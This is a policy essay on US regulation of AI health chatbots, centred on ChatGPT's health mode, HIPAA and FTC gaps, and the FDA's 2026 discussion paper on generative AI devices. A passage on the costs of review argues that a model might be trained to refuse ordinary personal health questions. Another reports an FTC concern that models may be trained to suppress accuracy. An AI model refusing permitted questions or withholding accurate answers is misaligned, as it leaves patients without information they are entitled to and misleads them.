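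OpenAI announces new models, but it decides what to tell users about how the models affect health answers. At the July launch, free users of the health mode got GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users could get GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model for health. Two people with identical records could therefore receive different explanations. OpenAI also limited the health mode to adults in July, but its November help page no longer states that limit and explains how parents can turn the feature off for a teenager. The maker of a cleared device would normally have to consider whether a new age group required another FDA review.

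The remaining gap is in privacy. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US medical privacy law, binds health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle records on their behalf. If a woman connects her hospital records to ChatGPT, HIPAA protects the hospital's copy but not the copy that OpenAI receives. Hospitals bound by HIPAA need a business associate agreement with a supplier before it can handle their records. OpenAI doesn't offer one for its consumer health mode and directs these hospitals to separate products. The same lab report can therefore have different legal protection depending on whether the patient or her hospital gives it to OpenAI.

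Claude for Healthcare, which Anthropic announced a few days after ChatGPT Health, also combines consumer tools with HIPAA-ready ones for organisations, according to Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch Health-Focused Version of Consumer LLMs*. PYMNTS reports that senators from both parties have raised concerns about health tools that HIPAA doesn't cover. The gap remains, though some states have tried to fill it. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires consent for many uses of consumer health data and lets people sue.

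OpenAI promises not to use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target advertising. It also promises to delete synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects the source. These promises are valuable, but OpenAI set them itself and can change them. In January it said health information would never flow from the health space into other chats. By July, ChatGPT could use connected records in any conversation with the user's permission, and the default setting was to request it. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions".

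### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The FTC has broad authority over companies that FDA and HIPAA rules do not cover. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises or makes health claims without adequate evidence.

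The FTC has already brought a deceptive-advertising case against an AI company. DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. A chatbot maker that advertised its product as equal to a doctor could face a similar case.

The FTC's power to act against deceptive advertising helps much less when a company makes modest claims. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, does not replace a doctor and is not for diagnosis, so a wrong answer about a statin doesn't by itself make its advertising deceptive. The same disclaimers help OpenAI argue that it is not selling a device. Arnold & Porter reported that the FTC, in a proposed policy statement, expressed concern that AI developers may be training models to suppress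 accuracy. That concern would not cover an unintentional error about a trial.

The FTC could instead call a dangerous product unfair. It would have to show that the product causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits do not outweigh. The last point would be hard to prove for a chatbot that many people find useful, and the FTC would normally be trying to prove it after people had already been hurt.

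The FTC's powers are strongest on privacy. Its Health Breach Notification Rule applies to companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records. These include electronic records that can draw on several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. ChatGPT's health mode, which combines hospital records with data from Apple Health, appears to meet this definition. It is less clear whether the rule applies when someone pastes one blood test into an ordinary chat.

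The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires covered companies to notify affected people and the FTC after a breach of unsecured health data. Breaches include disclosures that users did not authorise, as well as theft by hackers. In 2023 GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, paid $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers and failing to notify them. But the rule doesn't give patients all the protections of HIPAA, and it doesn't restrict uses they have agreed to.

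Privacy promises also limit how a company can change its product. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning for applying a revised privacy policy to data it already held. OpenAI avoided that problem with its early health chats by leaving them in a separate project with the old controls.

The FTC does little to fill the other gaps. It does not review chatbots before release, and no general FTC rule requires companies to report injuries or announce changes to a model. It can order companies to answer questions, and Steptoe notes that the FTC has sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots act as companions. Such an order could produce injury figures, but only for the companies and period it covered.

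### A narrow tool faces review and a broad one does not

UpDoc and ChatGPT's health mode both hold conversations with patients about their own data, but US regulators have treated them very differently.

| | UpDoc | ChatGPT's health mode |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Managing insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes | Understanding health information, not diagnosis or treatment |
| Range of questions | One disease and one kind of drug | Almost any health question |
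| Source of the advice | A fixed formula with limits set by a doctor | A language model |
| FDA review | Cleared in December 2025 | None |
| Changes to the software | Follow an agreed plan, and users are told | Decided by OpenAI |

Part of this difference is justified. UpDoc gives patients insulin doses, and a wrong dose can kill within hours. UpDoc is also easier to test because it has a stated purpose, whereas nobody could check every answer a general-purpose chatbot might give.

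A fairer comparison is with a dedicated version 4 of the statin tool, which is probably a device. A woman can ask ChatGPT for the same estimate by connecting her records and mentioning the STAREE trial. Her risk from a wrong estimate is no lower there and may be higher, because a dedicated tool can have fixed fields and a tested formula. But only the dedicated tool's maker has declared a purpose that clearly exposes its product to FDA review.

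Regulation depends partly on what companies claim because medical claims encourage people to rely on a product. But hundreds of millions of people already bring health questions to ChatGPT despite its disclaimers. The rule also encourages companies to describe their products vaguely, which gives patients less idea of what the products do well. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" while their makers waited for clearer rules.

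Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told the same publication that he wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Disclaimers would then no longer help companies avoid oversight. But the FDA's authority over devices depends on intended use, so the agency could not regulate every chatbot simply because people ask it medical questions. Congress would probably have to change the law.

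### What review could cost patients

The main argument against review is that it would deprive people of useful information. Reason puts the FDA's annual registration fee at $11,423, on top of the cost of testing, risk management and reports after sale. OpenAI could easily pay the fee, but these costs could keep a small company out of the market. Reason also notes that mental health professionals are in short supply, while chatbots are inexpensive and available at night. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to beneficial tools.

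For a general-purpose chatbot, the larger harm might come from refusals. A company that had to prove the safety of every personal health answer might train its model to decline such questions. The 74-year-old woman would then have to wait for an appointment to learn what her cholesterol result meant, or might turn to a less careful chatbot. Strict rules can also keep out the wrong product. In Europe, for example, patients can use ordinary ChatGPT but not the mode with the stronger privacy promises.

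But getting an answer does not by itself help a patient. Martin and Peile note that poorer users have a strong financial reason to believe a chatbot that wrongly tells them nothing is the matter, and may then face delayed treatment and higher bills. In the British trial, having a chatbot did not help people choose the right level of care.

Reason reports that the mental health chatbot Therabot reduced depressive symptoms by 51%. This is its best evidence of benefit and a good argument for letting patients use the product, but it complicates Reason's position because it also makes the product look like a treatment. If a company wants credit for such an effect, it is reasonable to ask it to test for harm as well.

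## Proposals to regulate by risk and tested competence

Disclaimers can help a company avoid device review because the FDA's authority depends on intended use. For products that are devices, the agency is now considering rules that would depend more on what a generative AI tells people and what happens if it is wrong. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not draft guidance and does not change policy, and the FDA left open whether the paper's ideas fit within the agency's existing legal powers.

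### Two axes of risk

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis describes whether the function only gives information, directs the user towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts entirely on its own. The other describes how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists several of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low in risk. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, as does telling a person with diabetes how to adjust their long-acting insulin, even though the software only gives advice in both cases. Software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below software that starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after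 a stroke. Both act without a clinician, but the clot-dissolving drug can cause fatal bleeding.

The grid resembles the international table that the EU uses to classify software and that the FDA used in its abandoned 2019 draft. The new grid adds software that acts by itself, and it uses the consequences of an error instead of the seriousness of the patient's condition. The second change is an improvement, because a wrong dose can be dangerous even if the illness is mild.

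In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which bases risk on the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, more independent software is more likely to cause harm because it has less oversight. But neither axis measures how often the software is wrong. Two tools that give the same kind of advice would occupy the same place on the grid even if one made ten times as many errors, so the FDA would have to rely on testing to tell them apart.

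### How an explanation becomes directive

The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". For example, a tool might tell the 74-year-old woman that people with her cholesterol and blood pressure gain the most from atorvastatin. She will have little doubt that this is a reason to take the drug, even though the output doesn't explicitly recommend it.

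Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such an output less directive, because patients may still act on the rest of the message. A man who reads that his chest pain is probably a strained muscle, and that he should talk to his doctor, may wait until Monday to call. The woman can stop taking atorvastatin tonight and see her doctor in a month. A disclaimer can still be evidence of how a company intends its product to be used, but that is a separate legal question.

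A tool can also move gradually from informing a patient to directing her treatment. Suppose the woman asks how many people took part in STAREE, then enters her LDL cholesterol, then mentions that her legs ache. The tool replies that statins can cause muscle pain, that the trial found no significant gain in disability-free survival, and that some people decide the benefit isn't worth the discomfort. Each statement could be defended as information, but together they come close to advice to stop taking her statin. Testing the tool one question at a time might miss this, so the FDA would assess conversations as they are likely to develop in practice.

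### Why tools for patients may rank higher

The FDA is considering whether a function carries more risk when patients use it than when professionals do, since patients may not recognise a wrong output (Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). It asks a similar question about generalists who use software in place of specialists. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this reasoning to the exemption for decision support, which requires independent review.

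Innolitics expects patient-facing functions to move up the consequences axis. That is a slightly odd adjustment, because an overdose does the same damage whoever reads the dose. The reader affects the chance that someone notices the mistake in time. This distinction matters to a maker that wants to reduce the risk, since it could add a pharmacist's review or a fixed upper limit on doses.

In its comments to the FDA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed any presumption that tools for patients are riskier. It wants the agency to consider how a tool's output leads to clinical action, including who reviews the output and how urgent the decision is. It argued that a tool that collects information for a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is fair, but the appointment only protects patients who wait for it before acting on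 the output.

For tools that tell people how soon to seek care, the FDA would consider both advice that is not urgent enough and advice that is too urgent. If regulators counted only missed emergencies, a tool could get a perfect score by sending everyone to hospital. Unnecessary hospital visits cost money, cause anxiety and may make people ignore later warnings. ChatGPT Health made both kinds of error in the Mount Sinai test.

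### The five versions on the grid

The FDA gives a risk score for a future cardiovascular event as an example of non-directive information, and part of version 4 is close to this. By analogy, the five versions of the statin tool would rank roughly as follows.

| Version | Place on the activity axis | What would make it more directive |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed summary | Non-directive | Persuasive wording, such as giving only the 30% reduction |
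| 2. Free answers about the trial | Non-directive at first | Follow-up questions about her own case |
| 3. Evidence filtered by what she enters | Non-directive but more personal | Ranking treatments by how well they suit her |
| 4. Evidence applied to her results | Between non-directive and action-directing | Presenting the expected gain as clearly worth the side effects |
| 5. Instruction | Action-directing | Ordering the drug itself, which would make it action-taking |

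The versions differ less on the other axis, because they all concern the same drug and disease. A woman misled by version 1 into thinking that statins don't work at her age could have the same stroke as a woman told by version 5 to stop taking them. The first woman is less likely to act on the summary, but that summary may mislead far more people. The grid is based on the harm to a person who relies on an error, not on how many people see it.

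Version 4 would benefit most from a graded approach. Under current US law it either is a device or isn't, and the answer can depend on small differences in wording. On the grid, slightly more directive wording could lead to slightly more testing. The Chamber supports the two axes but worries that the FDA will draw sharp lines across them, and that companies will then design products around the lines instead of the risk. It also wants objective criteria and worked examples from several fields of medicine. That request is reasonable, because two reviewers could easily disagree about where version 4 belongs.

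### An exam for the finished product

Nobody can test every question a patient might ask, so the FDA suggests evaluating generative devices somewhat like doctors, who also qualify without facing every possible case. The maker would first run a large set of non-clinical tests, which the FDA calls benchmarking, and then confirm the results under realistic conditions. The tests would cover "the final user-facing device", so a maker couldn't rely only on the language model's scores.

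According to Innolitics, the FDA lists ten elements in four groups and would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. For version 4, they might work like this:

- **Safety (three elements).** The tool should recognise that severe muscle pain with dark urine needs urgent care. It should stay within its subject when users try to manipulate it, without refusing ordinary questions, and admit when the evidence is uncertain.
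- **Clinical proficiency (four).** It should know the current guidelines and drug interactions, ask for missing facts, and handle units correctly, since an LDL cholesterol of 160 mg/dL is about 4.1 mmol/L in the units that many other countries use. It should also explain the result in language the patient understands, without pressuring her.
- **Generalizability (two).** Its advice should not change when she rewords the question or enters the same facts in another order. It should also work for people of different backgrounds and reading levels.
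- **Agentic conduct (one).** This applies to systems that plan and carry out several steps, so a tool that only answers questions might not need it.

The maker would set the methods and pass marks in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model. A language model could also grade if it met the same condition. The FDA also recognises that public test sets can be unrepresentative, too easy for current models, or already part of their training data. Independent organisations might maintain the test sets and run some of the assessment. Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could then compare products directly.

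An exam score doesn't predict how well patients will do with a model, as Bean and colleagues found in their British trial, so the second stage, clinical confirmation, is especially important for explainer tools. The FDA describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Run the device on past inputs from real patients.
2. Run it alongside real care without showing anyone the output, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
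3. Have trained actors play patients and talk to it.
4. Have clinicians judge its performance on real cases.
5. Study its use prospectively, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. But the first two methods cannot show whether patients misunderstand an explanation, because no patient reads it. Actors can respond to the device, but they have rehearsed the case and may describe it better than a worried patient would. Clinicians can judge whether an answer is right, but not whether the patient has understood it. For version 4, it would make sense to require at least a small study in which patients use the tool and then explain what they understood from it.

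The FDA also has to decide how well a device must perform. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency's suggestion of comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The median clinician is a reasonable standard for treatment advice, but the original paper is a better standard for an explanation of a trial, because a tool that exaggerates the results no more than a busy doctor does could still mislead the patient.

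Lenz and the Chamber both question the FDA's vocabulary. Lenz notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that new names may confuse them. The Chamber objects to "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device performs. More fundamentally, Lenz finds that the FDA does not explain how to write design requirements for software whose outputs vary, even though acceptance criteria should come from those requirements.

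### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if makers monitored their devices more closely afterwards. Makers could repeat the benchmark tests, pay independent clinicians to review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Other AI systems might do some of this work, but someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

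Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, proposed this exchange at an FDA meeting in 2024. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the model months before launch and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. But the exchange exposes the first users to more risk. Monitoring conversations would also catch some harms much more easily than others. A clinician reviewing a sample would notice a tenfold dose error, but not a heart attack two years later.

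Lenz observes that the FDA has accepted this kind of exchange in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to use it in practice. Current rules also require manufacturers to carry out new verification when they change a device's design, but a generative device may start to perform worse without any design change.

The FDA is considering a range of requirements for deliberate changes, from a record in the company's own files to authorisation before each change. A company can also agree a plan for future changes, as UpDoc did, but it can't easily plan for updates by the supplier of its language model. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate for a fixed version of the model and notice of any change. In 2024 it also suggested rerunning a test every night to detect changes the supplier had not announced.

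The FDA proposes voluntary Foundation Model Device Master Files to learn more about these models. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic could give the agency confidential information about a model's structure, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different groups of patients, and plans for announcing updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could then cite the file without seeing the confidential details. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to prove that its product was safe. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information, but Innolitics suggests they might do so to attract customers who want to build medical devices.

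### What the FDA left open

The FDA's grid applies only to products that already meet the legal definition of a device. The FDA did not say which functions meet that definition, so the main uncertainty for explainer tools remains. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also did not explain how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

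If ChatGPT tells a woman to stop taking atorvastatin, its answer is as directive as version 5 and could do the same harm. Yet the FDA could not apply the grid until it had decided that OpenAI intended that function for a medical purpose. The agency could treat a product's tendency to give directive answers as evidence of that intention, as it already can with a product's design. The FDA has not proposed this, but Hall Render advises companies to consider realistic outputs and conversations, as well as their own claims, when deciding whether a function is a device.

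Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy by approving individual products. It accepted the first plans for future changes in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. The first generative devices to reach the market could similarly set the standard.

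### Responses from doctors, patients and industry

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA had received more than 500 comments by the end of the consultation, and that their advice varied widely. The Chamber consulted device makers, developers of foundation models and health systems, so its letter reflects a broad range of business interests. The Chamber accepts the grid as a guide to risk management and evidence, but not as a new classification system. It also wants the FDA to decide whether each function is a device before applying the grid. If the agency did so case by case, makers of explainer tools would learn whether their tools are devices, which is unclear to them now.

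Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their products. That argument is even stronger for a tool sold directly to patients, since no doctor is involved to share the responsibility. Before the FDA's paper appeared, the American Medical Association (AMA) had called for risk-based oversight in a press release.

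The patient group Generation Patient also commented, arguing that oversight should not depend on how a company markets its chatbot. This position addresses the gap that the grid leaves. In its letter, the Chamber asks the FDA to exclude tools that fall outside the current definition of a device, which would keep that gap.

### Licensing AI as clinicians are licensed

Some doctors would take the comparison with medical training further and license the software itself. The FDA drew partly on a licensing framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in JAMA in 2026, but adapted it to device law. In *Should FDA require clinical licensure* (2026), Bressman separately proposes rigorous training before release and supervision during use as an alternative to the FDA's current routes to market. Bressman is concerned that these tools are already in wide use but avoid regulatory oversight.

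A licence suits a general-purpose chatbot better than device clearance in one respect. Device clearance requires a defined use, whereas a doctor's licence covers a broad field and relies on the doctor to recognise cases that need someone else. A legislature could also base the licensing requirement on what a chatbot does, just as a person who treats patients needs a licence even if they post a sign saying "not medical advice".

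But an exam is less informative about a model than about a person. A doctor who passes has also spent years seeing patients under supervision, and a person who can answer hard questions can usually answer easy ones. Models can do well on an exam and fail at something simpler. A fault in a model can also affect everyone who uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients. Bressman's proposal to supervise models during use would help with these problems, but the licensing board would need access to conversations and the staff to review them.

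Licensing would also need new law, since state medical boards are not set up to license software and Delaware has just ruled it out. Congress could create a national licence, but it would have to define how that licence relates to state law and to the FDA. Some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that do a doctor's work even when no formal licence is involved, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. A licence for software that only writes sentences would also face the free speech objection.

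Doctors disagree about how far these proposals should go. An AMA resolution in June 2026 called for a study of licensing for autonomous clinical AI, and one delegate insisted that medicine must remain under physicians' oversight (*AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026)). Doctors have relevant expertise but also a financial interest in who may give medical advice.

In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Freyer and colleagues considered options for regulating AI agents in health care. These ranged from enforcement discretion, which the FDA already uses, to a system in which agents would earn more autonomy much as medical professionals do. Enforcement discretion would leave the regulatory status of a general-purpose chatbot roughly unchanged. A system of earned autonomy would probably require legislation, for the same reasons a licence would.

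### A safe harbour for explaining sources

Under a narrower approach, the law could exempt a tool from device requirements if it answered from identified documents, showed the relevant passages and did not apply the evidence to the user's own results. The exemption would give the makers of versions 1 and 2 more certainty than the FDA's current policy on patient education does, and might cover a simple form of version 3.

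Citing a source doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation, as the exaggerated summaries in Peters and Chin-Yee's study show. A safe harbour should therefore require the maker to test the model's summaries against the original sources and publish the results. Patients could look up a cited passage, but they shouldn't have to check the summaries' accuracy themselves.

The FDA could create most of this protection through guidance. Protection from injury lawsuits would need an act of Congress or changes to state law, and would be hard to justify for a tool that misstated its source.

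### What would change for a general-purpose chatbot

| Proposal | Effect on a general-purpose chatbot | New legal power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk grid and tests before sale | None unless one of its functions is a device; that function would then need testing | Probably none for devices; an act of Congress to cover chatbots with no intended medical use |
| More monitoring after sale | Continuing checks on any device function | Possibly, according to Lenz |
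| Voluntary files on models | None directly, but its developer could help other companies get their devices reviewed | None, because the FDA already has a master file programme |
| Licensing | Could apply to any medical advice it gives, whatever its maker claims | New state laws or an act of Congress |
| Safe harbour for cited sources | Could protect a separate mode that only explains sources | None for FDA enforcement discretion; legislation for protection from lawsuits |

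The FDA's proposals could also widen the gap between dedicated tools and chatbots. A start-up that sold version 4 as a medical device might have to test it, confirm the results with patients and monitor it for years, while the maker of a general-purpose chatbot that gave the same estimate might do none of this.
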